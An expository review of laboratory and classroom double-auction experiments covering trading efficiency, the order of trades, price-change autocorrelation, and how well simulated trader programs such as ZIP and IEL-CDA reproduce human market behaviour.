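The efficiency gains that Sherstyuk and colleagues found are good evidence that people learn to trade. Comparing the first ten days with the next ten is imperfect, because only five of the 13 inexperienced groups with changing roles continued to day 20. But they also estimated how efficiency changed within each group, allowing for differences in market conditions, and these estimates imply a rise of about 20 percentage points between the first and tenth days. The previous day's price cannot explain this rise, because each day's supply was independent of the last.

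Among other things, people learned to avoid trades that reduced the two traders' total surplus. The share of these trades roughly halved after the first ten days. Trades that left total surplus unchanged did not become rarer, which suggests that people learned to avoid mistakes rather than to trade less.

Familiarity with a role seems to raise efficiency too. With the same total supplies, inexperienced groups with predictable roles were about 15 percentage points more efficient than those with changing roles. The two groups of experienced traders had even higher weighted efficiencies, at 99% and 95%, but each type had only one session, with eight and twelve people.

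Some of the improvement may still be specific to this design. Part of everyone's supply was the same, so a person with a large harvest could infer that others probably had large harvests too and that the price would be low. People could learn this connection from experience, but it wouldn't help them in a market with independent values.

Traders responded mostly to the current day's conditions when the market opened, but they were still slightly influenced by the previous day's closing price, which was irrelevant. Sherstyuk and colleagues measured current conditions by the midpoint between the highest buyer value and the lowest seller cost. The opening price was about 68 experimental dollars higher when this midpoint was 100 higher, and about 17 higher when the previous day's closing price was 100 higher. Relying on the previous day's price would have helped traders in a market with fixed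 values.

Markets with fixed values usually reach higher efficiency than these. Lin and colleagues use as a benchmark a 1984 experiment by Jon Ketcham, Vernon Smith and Arlington Williams, in which efficiency settled at around 96%. Multiple units, changing roles and re-trading probably explain much of the difference. Cason and Friedman's traders achieved high efficiency with random values when they had fixed roles. Sherstyuk and colleagues cite work by John Dickhaut and colleagues (2012), who found that re-trading reduced efficiency even when market conditions stayed the same. To measure the effect of new values alone, an experimenter would have to compare fixed and changing values under otherwise identical rules, which neither the Simon Fraser researchers nor Sherstyuk's group did.

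Memory probably affects price volatility more than it affects efficiency. Across all paid rounds, Smith's alpha averaged 17% in the three-unit market at Simon Fraser and 23% in the one-unit market. In Smith's ten tests, the median alpha was about 18% on the first day and 5% on the last. Markets with new values thus remained about as volatile as Smith's markets were on the first day, though this comparison is rough because the schedules differed.

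The classroom markets support the same conclusion. Lin and colleagues fitted a curve to the results from successive days and projected that, over 25 days, alpha would fall from 20.6% to 8.6% while efficiency would stay at about 92%. Repeating a market can apparently make its prices much steadier without helping traders capture more of the surplus.

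## Evidence on the order in which traders transact

High-value buyers and low-cost sellers tend to trade early, but economists' descriptions of how strong this tendency is seem to conflict. In the early 1990s, researchers listing the regularities of laboratory markets described the rank correlation between the actual and efficient orders of trades as low. Cason and Friedman found that trades with a larger surplus tend to come earlier. In 2020, Lin and colleagues reported "robust correlations" between traders' surplus and their place in the order. Joseph Tao-yi Wang (王道一), one of those colleagues, called the correlations "robust, strong" in *General Economic Principles of Bargaining and Trade*, an abstract for a talk on the same study.

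A correlation of 0.3 that appears in every data set is both "low" and "robust", since "robust" usually means that researchers keep finding it. But the correlations described in these two ways also differ in size, partly because the rules of some markets push people towards the efficient order.

### Thousands of classroom markets

By far the largest data set comes from MobLab, the teaching platform that Lin and colleagues studied. The 2,000 classroom experiments in their paper's title include bargaining games as well as markets. The double-auction data cover 9,023 trading days in markets that teachers in North America, Europe and Asia ran between 2013 and 2017. Students posted quotes with a slider or clicked a button to accept the best quote on the other side, and everyone could see the outstanding quotes and past trades. Most classes played for only one or two days.

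Across the 8,492 days with at least four trades, the rank correlation averaged −0.54 for buyers and 0.52 for sellers. The efficient order would give −1 for buyers and 1 for sellers. The standard deviation across days was 0.28 for both groups.

Chance cannot explain these averages, because with so many days each would have a standard error of only 0.003 if the days were independent. But both averages are far from what the efficient order would give. On a day with eight trades, a correlation of 0.54 means that buyers are about 2.2 places (root mean square) from their efficient position, compared with 3.2 places in a random order.

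The classroom correlations can therefore fairly be called "robust" but not "strong". Lin and colleagues report that the correlations in Cason and Friedman's markets were weaker than their own, so "low" describes those better. Those markets also had so few trades per day that any single day's correlation was mostly noise.

### How much order the rules create

The two paid experiments at Simon Fraser University, one using the schedules of MobLab's default market, help explain why correlations differ between studies. In the next table, the classroom figures are from Lin and colleagues, and the rest are from Anufriev and colleagues. Anufriev and colleagues let the random traders make about as many offers per round as people did.

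| Market | Buyers' rank correlation | Sellers' rank correlation | Autocorrelation of price changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom, all sizes | −0.54 | 0.52 | −0.46 |
| Classroom, 6 traders or fewer | −0.69 | 0.67 | −0.43 |
| Classroom, 36 traders or more | −0.42 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Simon Fraser, three units each | −0.44 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Simon Fraser, one unit each | −0.06 | 0.21 | −0.81 |
| Random traders, three units each | −0.30 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
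| Random traders, one unit each | −0.07 | 0.08 | −0.40 |

In the three-unit market, the human correlations are six or seven standard errors from zero. They are also stronger than the random traders' correlations, which suggests at first that people have some tendency of their own to trade in the efficient order.

However, this comparison is misleading because the random traders completed only 3.5 trades per round, while people completed 7.7. Everyone had to trade their best unit first, and this rule affects the order more when traders trade more units. Nearly all of the first few trades involve a best unit, so the rule hardly affects their order. Later trades increasingly involve second and third units, which the rule forces to come late.

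In this market, the buyers' first, second and third units form three separate tiers of value. If buyers took their turns at random, the rule alone would produce these correlations:

| Units traded | Average correlation from the rule alone |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.47 |
| 15 | 0.71 |

With close to eight trades per round, the rule alone would produce a correlation of almost 0.47. The correlation among human traders was 0.44 for buyers and 0.50 for sellers, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.08. The rule can therefore account for the whole correlation in the three-unit market, and there is no clear sign that people with more to gain traded sooner for any other reason.

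The one-unit market removes the rule's effect, and most of the correlation disappears. The correlations are −0.06 for buyers and 0.21 for sellers, each with a standard error of 0.15, so neither differs reliably from zero or from the random traders' figures. This is only weak evidence of no ordering, because the true correlation could be as strong as about −0.36 for buyers or 0.5 for sellers.

The same calculation makes the classroom figures less impressive. If students in the default market used their best units first and traded between 8 and 15 units a day, the rule would produce a correlation between 0.47 and 0.71. The actual averages of 0.54 and 0.52 are in the lower part of that range. But teachers chose other schedules in most of the markets, where the rule's effect could be larger or smaller.

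### Who makes offers first

Anufriev and colleagues found clearer evidence of ordering in the timing of offers in the one-unit market. The correlation between a person's value or cost and when they made offers was −0.15 for buyers and 0.29 for sellers. Both are statistically significant, with one-sided p-values of 0.03 and 0.0003, but small. As with the classroom trades, the tendency is dependable but leaves most of the order unexplained.

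Even this tendency may not mean that people with more to gain are more eager to make offers, because traders stop making offers once they have traded their only unit. The buyer with a value of 100 may trade and leave after a few seconds, while the buyer with a value of 50 can rarely find a profitable trade and may keep bidding until the market closes. Late bids would then come mostly from low-value buyers, even if everyone still in the market were equally likely to bid at any moment.

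### Market size and experience

The classroom correlations were much stronger in small markets than in large ones. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people behave more strategically when they have few competitors, as the theories of Wilson and Friedman assume. Extra-marginal trades accounted for 31% of the lost surplus in the smallest markets and 53% in the largest.

The best-unit-first rule probably explains a little of the difference in correlations between small and large markets. In a small market, the same person trades again sooner, so the rule determines more of the order. If everyone trades three units and the values form separate tiers as in the default market, the rule alone gives a correlation of 0.75 with three buyers and 0.68 with eighteen, a gap of 0.07 compared with the observed difference of about 0.25. Classes with small markets may also have differed in other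 ways, because teachers decided how many students to put in each market.

Experience slightly weakened the link between value and trading order. On the first day, the average correlations were −0.54 for buyers and 0.53 for sellers. From the fourth day onwards, they were −0.51 and 0.47. A plausible reason is that experienced traders know roughly what the price will be. On the first day, a buyer with a value of 150 has more reason to accept an ask of 125 than one with a value of 130. Once both expect to pay about 112, they will both turn down 125 and accept 110, so their values have less effect on when they trade.

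Lin and colleagues see this decline as support for a theory by David Easley and John Ledyard about how traders adjust between days. The theory also predicts that each day's prices will stay within the previous day's range. About 15% of the classroom trades fell outside that range, compared with 6% in the eight experiments that Easley and Ledyard analysed. The evidence from the decline is limited, because only 440 of the 8,492 days were a fourth day or later. Classes that continued that long may have been unusual from the start.

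### Why price changes tend to reverse

The autocorrelation of successive price changes distinguishes more clearly between the three theories of trading within a day. Wilson's theory predicts zero autocorrelation, Friedman's predicts a positive value, and random bidding predicts a negative one.

Successive price changes in human markets are clearly negatively correlated. Lin and colleagues found an autocorrelation of −0.46 across about 121,000 pooled pairs of changes, and between −0.46 and −0.41 in every country. Cason and Friedman's inexperienced traders and both groups at Simon Fraser showed the same pattern.

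Bid-ask bounce could produce negative autocorrelation in price changes even if traders keep their bids and asks the same. Suppose the best bid is 105 and the best ask is 115. If a buyer accepts the ask, then a seller accepts the bid, then another buyer accepts an ask of 115, the price goes from 115 to 105 and back. Lin and colleagues tested this explanation by separating trades in which someone accepted a bid from trades in which someone accepted an ask. The autocorrelations within the two groups were −0.41 and −0.45, so bounce explains little of the pattern.

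The classroom result is close to −0.5, the value for prices that are independent random draws. This does not prove that people bid at random, because differences in patience or bargaining skill could also make each price depend partly on who happened to trade. But it does show that such irregular variation is large compared with any lasting movement in the price. For example, suppose the price has an underlying level that moves in independent steps, and each trade adds an unrelated error. An autocorrelation of −0.46 then implies that the steps have about a fifth of the variance of the errors.

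The classroom prices did fall during the day, on average from 15% above equilibrium towards a level about 2% above it. Friedman's model describes this kind of gradual adjustment, but the adjustment was too small relative to the price fluctuations between trades to make the autocorrelation positive. The high starting prices also conflict with the early advantage for buyers in the 104 computerised markets of Ikica and colleagues, so that advantage may not be universal.

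At Simon Fraser, Anufriev and colleagues calculated the autocorrelation for each round and averaged the results. The average for the three-unit market was −0.30, with a standard error of 0.11, so it is clearly below zero but compatible with the random traders' −0.40.

The average coefficient of −0.81 in the one-unit market, with a standard error of 0.15, looks more extreme than random trading can explain. It is partly due to the short rounds, because the coefficient for a round with four trades can only be 1 or −1. If the four prices were independent draws from a normal distribution, the coefficient would be −1 in about seven rounds out of ten, and the average would be about −0.46. An average of −0.81 means that it was −1 in roughly nine rounds out of ten. People's prices may really have alternated more than random ones, but there were too few four-trade rounds to establish this firmly.

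Anufriev and colleagues suggest that the autocorrelation was less negative in the three-unit market because prices there trended upward. If the units traded in the efficient order and each pair split the gain equally, the price in that market would rise from 100 cents to 112, by one cent with each trade. In the one-unit market, it would start at 65 cents and stay close to that. But a steady trend adds the same amount to every price change, which does not affect an ordinary correlation, so a trend could explain the difference only if it were irregular.

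### How the three theories fare

Wilson's model fits these data worst. It predicts rank correlations of 1 and an autocorrelation of zero, but in the classroom markets the rank correlations were about 0.5 and the autocorrelation was −0.46. Nearly half of the lost surplus came from extra-marginal trades, which cannot occur in the model. Trades in small markets came closer to the predicted order, but their autocorrelation was −0.43, no nearer to zero than in large markets.

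Friedman's model fits the evidence on trading order better, because it predicts only a loosely efficient order, but it gets the sign of the autocorrelation wrong. The evidence on lost surplus is harder to use against it. Lin and colleagues take both Friedman's and Wilson's models to predict that surplus is lost only through missed trades, but traders in Friedman's model can start with mistaken beliefs about prices, which may also result in trades of extra-marginal units.

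Random bidding correctly predicts the negative autocorrelation, the loose order and the presence of displacement. Lin and colleagues simulated the default market 10,000 times with random traders. They compared each classroom day's two rank correlations and autocorrelation with the region that contained 95% of the simulated results. They concluded that the data supported random bidding much more strongly than earlier evidence had. But a "non-negligible portion" of the days fell outside the region, mostly in the direction that the two more sophisticated theories predict.

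Even if every student had bid at random in the default market, about 5% of the days would have fallen outside the simulated region. That region applied only to the default market, but the comparison included days from markets with other schedules and numbers of traders, so some days may have fallen outside for that reason alone. A cleaner test would simulate random traders separately for each schedule and market size.

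In the paid experiments, people captured 70% of the available surplus in the three-unit market and 81% in the one-unit market. Random traders making about as many offers per round captured 40% and 50%. With unlimited time, random traders would make almost all the profitable trades, but people needed far fewer offers to find most of them. Anufriev and colleagues rejected the random-trader model for both markets in a joint test of eight statistics, including efficiency, the rank correlations and the autocorrelation.

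According to Anufriev and colleagues, Cason and Friedman concluded that none of the three theories "adequately explains price formation in double auction markets". They recommended random bidding as the natural null hypothesis, the baseline that any more complicated theory should beat. The later data support this judgement. Random bidding predicts the correct signs, but it cannot explain how efficiently people use their offers or why their prices become steadier from day to day.

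### The objection that unpaid students traded at a loss

The classroom evidence would be less convincing if it came from careless trading. MobLab's slider turned red when a student was about to offer a losing price, but the software still allowed the offer, and most students had no money at stake. Anufriev and colleagues therefore consider these markets a poor test of theories that assume people avoid losses.

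Lin and colleagues repeated the analysis without the loss-making trades. The buyers' correlation weakened from −0.54 to −0.51, while the sellers' strengthened from 0.52 to 0.57. The autocorrelation changed from −0.46 to −0.43. None of these changes would alter their conclusions.

This check cannot fully answer the objection, because deleting a trade from the record does not undo its effects on the rest of the market. If a seller with a cost of 120 sells at 90, a seller with a lower cost may lose a customer, and everyone sees an unusually low price.

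Arifovic, Donmez and colleagues (2022), in *Individual evolutionary learning and zero-intelligence in the continuous double auction*, compared simulated traders with 2,090 of the classroom observations. They got a very good fit when 30% of the simulated traders quoted random prices between 0 and 250, even at a loss, and the other 70% adapted their offers to market conditions. Adaptive traders alone were enough to fit the paid three-unit market at Simon Fraser. This suggests that the classroom markets contained much more careless trading than the paid ones, but it does not show that 30% of the students traded carelessly, since other mixtures might fit as well.

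The paid markets answer the objection better, at least for trading order. If students' carelessness had hidden a strong tendency towards the efficient order, the correlations for paid participants with the same schedule should have been much closer to 1. They were −0.44 and 0.50, about the same as in the classrooms or slightly weaker. Price changes were also negatively correlated in the paid markets. The objection is more serious for the classroom figures on efficiency and displacement.

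Several researchers on both sides have ties to MobLab. Lin and colleagues disclosed that some of them had worked for the company or owned part of it, and Ledyard, who co-wrote both papers on the Simon Fraser data, is on its board. The classroom data are public, so others can check the calculations.

### When a weak order costs surplus

Trading only loosely in order of values and costs does not reduce efficiency if prices stay near equilibrium and people have time to finish trading. Buyers who value the good below the steady price and sellers whose costs are above it would lose money by trading, so they stay out even if the other traders transact in a random order.

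The order of trades matters more when prices are widely scattered, because an extra-marginal buyer can find a cheap unit before a higher-value buyer does. In the classrooms, days with a higher Smith's alpha tended to be less efficient. The correlation between alpha and efficiency was −0.07 over the first three days and −0.41 from the fourth day onwards. Early in a market, many people miss profitable trades for other reasons, which may hide the effect of scattered prices.

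Displacement can become serious in markets without public quotes. *A classroom market experiment* (2024) reports on 243 markets in which students walked around a room and bargained in pairs, with no live display of prices. This format is close to Chamberlin's and is not a double auction, so the results are not evidence about trading order in double auctions. Prices varied widely, and about 60% of the markets had more trades than theory predicts, which lowered efficiency. In the MobLab markets, where everyone saw the quotes, the number of trades was about 10% below the prediction.

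A weak order can also reduce the surplus traders capture when time runs out, because some of the most valuable trades may not have happened yet. At Simon Fraser, traders would have captured 12 or 13 percentage points more of the surplus in each market if they had made the same number of trades in the efficient order, in which the most valuable trades come first.

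## Simulated traders that learn

To explain why human prices become steadier, a program must carry information from one trade or day to the next, which random traders don't do. The best-known adaptive programs carry over a profit margin, a record of recent offers, or a pool of possible markups. Their designers compared them with human data in very different ways, from looking at price charts to testing whole distributions of outcomes.

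### A profit margin that adjusts

Cliff and Bruten introduced the ZIP ("zero-intelligence plus") trader in 1997 as a slightly more intelligent alternative to random bidding. As Cliff (2006) describes in *ZIP60*, each trader has a limit price λ, which is its value or cost, and a profit margin μ. A seller asks λ(1 + μ) and a buyer bids λ(1 − μ).

Traders adjust their margins after each quote, whether or not anyone accepts it. A seller raises its margin after a trade at a price above its own ask, because it could have charged more. It lowers its margin if another seller accepts a bid below its ask, or if buyers ignore a rival's cheaper ask. Buyers follow the mirror image of these rules. Each adjustment moves the trader's quote *p* part of the way towards a target τ close to the latest quote in the market:

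new quote = *p* + β(τ − *p*)

The learning rate β sets the step size. Suppose a seller with a cost of 55 has a margin of 40% and so asks 77. Another seller then accepts a bid of 70. With a target of 69 and a learning rate of 0.3, the first seller's ask falls to 77 − 0.3 × 8 = 74.6, a margin of 35.6%. A momentum term blends in earlier adjustments, so a single odd quote has less effect.

ZIP traders carry their profit margins over to the next day, which lets prices settle over several days. Because these margins can fall to zero, competition can push ZIP sellers' asks down towards the equilibrium price in a market like Smith's fourth test, where every seller's cost equals that price. Random sellers keep asking for more than the equilibrium price.

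Cliff and Bruten ran groups of ZIP traders in markets similar to those of Smith and of Gode and Sunder. They found the results "significantly closer to the human data" than those of random traders. This supports ZIP as an account of how prices converge, but offers little evidence about who trades first or which units go untraded.

Later work on ZIP moved further from human data. Cliff had set the original eight parameters by educated guess. The 2006 version had 60 parameters, and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the best candidates and varies them, searched for good values over more than 97 billion simulated trading days. The algorithm favoured traders whose markets reached equilibrium quickly and stably, even after sudden changes in supply or demand. People lose surplus and trade at scattered prices, so tuning a program for fast, stable equilibrium may make it a worse model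 of human traders.

Chaggar, Noble and Cliff used ZIP programs instead of human traders to compare markets where traders receive new units once a day with markets where they receive them continuously. This is useful only if the programs resemble people in the relevant ways. *Toward an Agent-Based Computational Modeling of Bargaining Strategies* disputes that either random or ZIP traders do, arguing that real traders care about their own profits and have no reason to follow a simple rule just because a market of traders who followed it would be efficient.

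### Beliefs built from past offers

Gjerstad and Dickhaut (1995), in *Price Formation in Double Auctions*, proposed traders who choose the most profitable offer, given their beliefs about what others will accept. Sellers form these beliefs from the quotes leading up to the last few trades:

belief in ask *a* = accepted quotes at *a* or higher / (accepted quotes at *a* or higher + rejected asks at *a* or lower)

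The seller assumes that a buyer who paid 72 would also have paid 62, and that buyers who refused an ask of 66 would also have refused 72. The seller then picks the ask with the highest expected surplus, the profit multiplied by the believed probability that the ask will be accepted. Buyers do the same with bids.

Suppose recent trades took place at 60, 62 and 72, and buyers rejected asks of 66 and 75. Two sellers with costs of 30 and 55 would calculate:

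| Ask | Belief that a buyer will accept | Expected surplus, cost 30 | Expected surplus, cost 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 30.0 | 5.0 |
| 62 | 100% | 32.0 | 7.0 |
| 66 | 50% | 18.0 | 5.5 |
| 72 | 50% | 21.0 | 8.5 |
| 75 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The model imposes the 0.1% minimum so that trading can always start. The low-cost seller chooses the safe ask of 62, while the other seller takes a risk by asking 72. In practice, each program picks a random price near its best one, because simulated prices were unstable without this experimentation.

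Traders also tend to act sooner when they expect more surplus. Each waits a random time, and its chance of making the next offer equals its share of all traders' expected surplus. Here the seller with a cost of 30 is almost four times as likely to act next as the seller with a cost of 55. This doesn't require a central organiser who knows the traders' costs.

Gjerstad and Dickhaut compared 100 simulations with seven human markets, mostly from the 1984 experiment of Ketcham, Smith and Williams. Four buyers and four sellers could each trade three units a day for nine days, and the equilibrium price was $2.35. The simulated traders remembered the last five trades.

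| | People | Belief model | Random traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from equilibrium price, first two days | 10.1 cents | 13.8 cents | 27.6 cents |
| Average distance, last two days | 2.2 cents | 3.1 cents | 20.9 cents |
| Efficiency, first two days | 90.7% | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Efficiency, last two days | 97.0% | 99.9% | 96.7% |

Prices in the model approach equilibrium much as they do in human markets. They start slightly further from equilibrium and converge at a similar rate, while random traders' prices hardly get any closer.

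The simulated traders match people much less well on efficiency. People lost 9.3% of the surplus on the first two days, while the simulated traders lost only 2.1%. By the last two days, the losses were 3.0% and 0.1%. Random traders, which don't learn, came closer to the human figure at the end. The learning model's near-perfect efficiency means that it leaves out whatever makes people miss good trades or let the wrong people trade.

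The model also produces negatively correlated price changes, as in human markets. One simulation shows a likely reason. After five days, the best ask for most sellers was $2.34 and the best bid for most buyers was $2.37. Whether the next price was slightly high or slightly low was close to random, because it depended largely on which side happened to act first.

In another simulation, Gjerstad and Dickhaut raised all values and costs by 50 cents after the fifth day, and prices settled near the new equilibrium by the end of the second day after the change. Smith's graduate students also adjusted substantially within two days of a change, but they overshot first.

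The comparison with people did not cover the order of trades, which the timing rule ties closely to expected surplus. If two sellers with costs of $1.40 and $2.30 both plan to ask $2.34, the first expects over 20 times as much surplus as the second and is therefore over 20 times as likely to act next. In the classroom markets of Lin and colleagues, the link between surplus and trading order was only moderate, and it weakened slightly as traders gained experience.

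### A loose test of resemblance

Researchers have sometimes reported agreement with human markets on much weaker evidence. Chen and Tai (2003), in *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency in Double Auction Markets*, described their simulations as "largely consistent with the stylized facts observed in experimental economics". Each of their eight traders had 50 bargaining strategies, written as small computer programs, and used one at random each day. After every 100 days, the simulation copied, recombined and randomly changed the strategies that had earned the most to form a new generation. Each simulation ran for 10,000 days, in each of 20 randomly generated markets.

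Chen and Tai studied whether smarter traders make markets less efficient. They ran one set of simulations in which traders could not bid above their values or ask below their costs, and another in which they could. Such bids and asks can be sensible because trades took place halfway between the best bid and the best ask. A buyer with a value of 80 who bids 95 against an ask of 55 beats rival buyers and still pays only 75. But against an ask of 75, the same bid leads to a price of 85 and a loss. Efficiency averaged 96% with the restriction and 88% without it.

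The comparison with people was not strict. Chen and Tai measured Smith's alpha and efficiency, but not the order of trades or the causes of lost surplus. Random traders reach about 97% efficiency in the market that Gjerstad and Dickhaut used, so an efficiency of 96% is not evidence of human-like learning. As evidence on prices, Chen and Tai pointed to charts of three markets with a single equilibrium price or a narrow range. Prices in these markets moved quickly to equilibrium and then fluctuated slightly, as they would with many kinds of program.

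The time scales also differ. Smith's students converged in three to six days, but these programs did not revise their strategies until day 100, so any improvement within the length of a human experiment would have to come from something other than the evolution of strategies.

### Learning from offers not made

Individual evolutionary learning (IEL) also keeps a pool of strategies for each trader, but scores them by what they *would have* earned. A trader can therefore evaluate a hundred possible offers after a single market event, and the pool can change at every step instead of every 100 days.

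Anufriev, Arifovic and colleagues (2010), in *Efficiency of Continuous Double Auctions under Individual Evolutionary Learning*, first applied individual evolutionary learning to repeated double auctions in which each trader's value or cost stayed the same from day to day. Each simulated trader chose one offer before the day began. These traders captured more surplus than random ones. When they could see all the offers from earlier days, those who traded learned to bid and ask within the equilibrium range. When they had only summary information, they made offers close to their own values and costs, and prices were more volatile.

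The prediction that public quotes steady prices fits evidence from the New York Stock Exchange, where volatility fell after the exchange opened its order book to the public in 2002. The predicted offers fit Smith's tenth test less well, since people in that test heard every quote and still called out extreme bids and asks. They could revise their offers at any time, so they risked little by opening with an extreme bid. A simulated trader with only one offer a day could not revise it until the next day.

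A later version by Arifovic and colleagues allowed repeated offers within a day. If a buyer can afford the best ask, every bid in the pool high enough to accept it scores the buyer's value minus the ask, and all other bids score zero. The buyer therefore almost always accepts an ask it can afford, even a poor one. Compared with random bidding, this brought efficiency closer to the human level but made average prices fit the human data less well.

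### One step of the revised model

IEL-CDA, the model that Anufriev and colleagues tested at Simon Fraser, makes two main changes. Traders with more to gain are more likely to make the next offer, and traders are reluctant to accept terms worse than those of recent trades.

Each buyer has a pool of 100 "markdowns" between 0 and 1. A markdown ε turns into a bid through

bid = value − ε × (value − lowest allowed bid)

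Sellers have markups that work the same way in reverse. At each step, the program has a 3.3% chance of replacing each item in the pool with a new random number. It then refills the pool by repeatedly drawing two items and copying the one with the higher score. While a good markdown is still rare, this roughly doubles the number of copies of it at each step.

In one example from the five-pair market, with bids allowed from zero, two pairs have already traded, at 72 and 66. The remaining buyers have values of 100, 81 and 50, and the remaining sellers have costs of 30, 55 and 66. The seller with cost 55 is asking 70, and the buyer with value 50 is bidding 48.

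A buyer's markdown gets a score only if the resulting bid is above the best ask, 70, and at most 72, the higher of the last two prices. The buyer with value 100 can bid 71 by using a markdown of 0.29. The trade would take place at the standing ask of 70, so the score is 30. For the buyer with value 81, a bid in the same range has a score of 11. Sellers will not knowingly accept less than 66, the lower of the last two prices, so the bid of 48 gives them no score.

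The chance of acting next is proportional to expected surplus. If both buyers have a suitable markdown in their pools, the chances are:

| Trader | Gain from accepting the best quote | Chance of acting next, older model | Chance of acting next, IEL-CDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, value 100 | 30 | 17% | 73% |
| Buyer, value 81 | 11 | 17% | 27% |
| Buyer, value 50 | none | 17% | 0% |
| Seller, cost 30 | 18 | 17% | 0% |
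| Seller, cost 55 | none | 17% | 0% |
| Seller, cost 66 | none | 17% | 0% |

In the older model, the seller with cost 30 has a one in six chance of acting next and, if so, would almost certainly accept the bid of 48, far below recent prices. An extra-marginal buyer would then get the unit. In IEL-CDA, one of the two high-value buyers acts next and pays 70.

If the last two prices had been 64 and 68, an ask of 70 would look expensive and no markdown would earn a score. The program would then choose one of the six traders with equal probability, and that trader would pick at random from its pool. A trader might still accept the ask by chance, but the market could go several steps without a trade.

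### Why the two changes work against each other

Choosing traders by expected surplus raises efficiency because the most valuable trades tend to happen before time runs out. Reluctance to accept poor terms lowers it because traders turn down profitable deals and some never get a better one. Anufriev and colleagues simulated each change separately and together:

| Version | Efficiency, three units each | Efficiency, one unit each |
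|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 79.8% | 87.6% |
| Selection by surplus only | 92.2% | 94.0% |
| Reluctance only | 58.1% | 73.3% |
| Both changes | 67.8% | 85.5% |
| People | 70.2% | 81.1% |

In the three-unit market, selection by surplus adds 12 percentage points on its own and reluctance subtracts 22. Neither change alone would match human traders in both markets.

Reluctance lowers efficiency even though it prevents some displacement. In the one-unit market without selection by surplus, it cuts the average extra-marginal share of the loss from 79% to 40%. But trades per round fall from 4.0 to 3.2, and the surplus lost through missed trades exceeds the surplus gained by preventing displacement.

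A longer memory makes traders less reluctant, because they compare an offer with the *worst* price they remember. With both changes in place, efficiency in the three-unit market rises from 61.8% when traders remember one price to 74.5% when they remember five.

### Comparing whole distributions

Matching an average is a weak test of a model, because a market with 70% efficiency every day has the same average as one that alternates between 40% and 100%. Anufriev and colleagues therefore compared the full distributions of efficiency and average price across human rounds with those from 100,000 simulated rounds of each model. The simulated rounds again had about as many offers each as the human rounds.

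The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A gap of 0.86 means that, at some level of efficiency, the share of rounds at or below that level differs by 86 percentage points between the two sets. The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of rounds came from the same distribution.

| Market | Model | Efficiency gap (*p*) | Price gap (*p*) | Both together (*p*) |
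|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three units | Random | 0.86 (<0.01) | 0.11 (0.93) | <0.01 |
| Three units | Older IEL | 0.37 (<0.01) | 0.34 (0.01) | <0.01 |
| Three units | IEL-CDA | 0.18 (0.41) | 0.21 (0.22) | 0.29 |
| One unit | Random | 0.67 (<0.01) | 0.21 (0.23) | <0.01 |
| One unit | Older IEL | 0.26 (0.06) | 0.13 (0.80) | 0.03 |
| One unit | IEL-CDA | 0.18 (0.40) | 0.08 (0.99) | 0.38 |

The joint tests reject random bidding and the older model in both markets, but not IEL-CDA. Random bidding fails only on efficiency. Its price distributions are compatible with the human ones, so a test of prices alone would not have rejected it.

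Passing these tests is weaker evidence for a model than failing them is against it. With only 24 human rounds, a model's efficiency distribution can differ from the human one by up to about 27 percentage points before the test rejects it at the 5% level. The researchers also treated rounds as independent, although the same ten people played all the rounds of a session. If results within a session were similar, the evidence against the older model is weaker than the *p*-values imply. But this hardly matters for random bidding, which fails by a wide margin.

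The researchers may also have fitted the model to the data. They took the pool size and the 3.3% replacement rate from earlier applications of IEL, but chose a memory of two prices because it worked well here. The best memory length was two prices in the three-unit market and three in the one-unit market. Each length also passed in the other market, which is a useful check. A memory of one or five prices failed the efficiency test in the three-unit market.

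### Trading order and the causes of lost surplus

The next table compares IEL-CDA with people on the other regularities. Standard errors for the human averages are in parentheses.

| | People, three units | IEL-CDA, three units | People, one unit | IEL-CDA, one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades per round | 7.7 (0.34) | 6.8 | 3.4 (0.22) | 3.7 |
| Buyers' rank correlation | −0.44 (0.06) | −0.41 | −0.06 (0.15) | −0.16 |
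| Sellers' rank correlation | 0.50 (0.08) | 0.46 | 0.21 (0.15) | 0.24 |
| Average extra-marginal share of loss | 6% (2) | 2% | 29% (9) | 58% |
| Smith's alpha | 17% (3) | 17% | 23% (3) | 25% |
| Autocorrelation of price changes | −0.30 (0.11) | −0.48 | −0.81 (0.15) | −0.50 |

The simulated and human rank correlations are close, but this is weak evidence for the model. The best-unit-first rule alone could produce the human correlations in the three-unit market, and random traders also match those in the one-unit market. The researchers also introduced selection by surplus partly because people with more to gain had made earlier offers in the one-unit experiment, so some agreement on the order of trades in that market follows from the model's design.

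IEL-CDA most clearly fails to match the human data on the cause of lost surplus in the one-unit market. Extra-marginal trades account for an average of 58% of the simulated loss but 29% of the human loss, a difference of about three standard errors. This is still an improvement on the older model, whose figure was 75%. The simulated traders complete slightly more trades than people do, so less of their loss comes from missed trades and more from extra-marginal ones. In the three-unit market, by contrast, they complete about one trade too few per round.

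The joint test of eight averages that rejected random traders includes every average in the table, and it does not reject IEL-CDA in either market (*p* = 0.43 and 0.45). But a joint test of eight measures has to allow for one of them being far off by chance, so it can fail to reject a model that gets one regularity clearly wrong.

IEL-CDA also covers only one day. Traders begin each day with a fresh random pool and no remembered prices, so prices would be no steadier on a simulated tenth day than on the first. Anufriev and colleagues propose testing the model on repeated days, which may require further changes to it, and comparing it with the belief model of Gjerstad and Dickhaut on new data. They also suggest allowing occasional loss-making offers, which people sometimes make but these simulated traders never do.

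## Trading tournaments and markets mixing people with programs

Entrants in a trading tournament write programs to make money, not to imitate people. If a market of these programs shows the same regularities as human markets, those regularities are probably due more to the rules of trading than to human psychology. Researchers drew up their list of patterns in human markets in the early 1990s with this comparison in mind.

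### The Santa Fe tournament

The idea for the best-known tournament came from a March 1988 meeting at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. The organisers took inspiration from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who had invited people to submit programs for a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. According to the manual for entrants, Santa Fe Institute's *Double Auction Tournament* (1989), the organisers wanted to learn whether complex strategies would beat simple ones, whether a market of programs would be as efficient as a human one, whether bubbles and crashes would occur, and whether anyone could easily tell the programs' behaviour from people's.

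Each game had one or more rounds, and each round had one or more periods, the equivalent of trading days. A program could buy or sell up to four units per period. Its values or costs stayed the same throughout a round and usually changed in the next. The tournament therefore combined repeated days with new market conditions, two designs that experimenters usually use separately.

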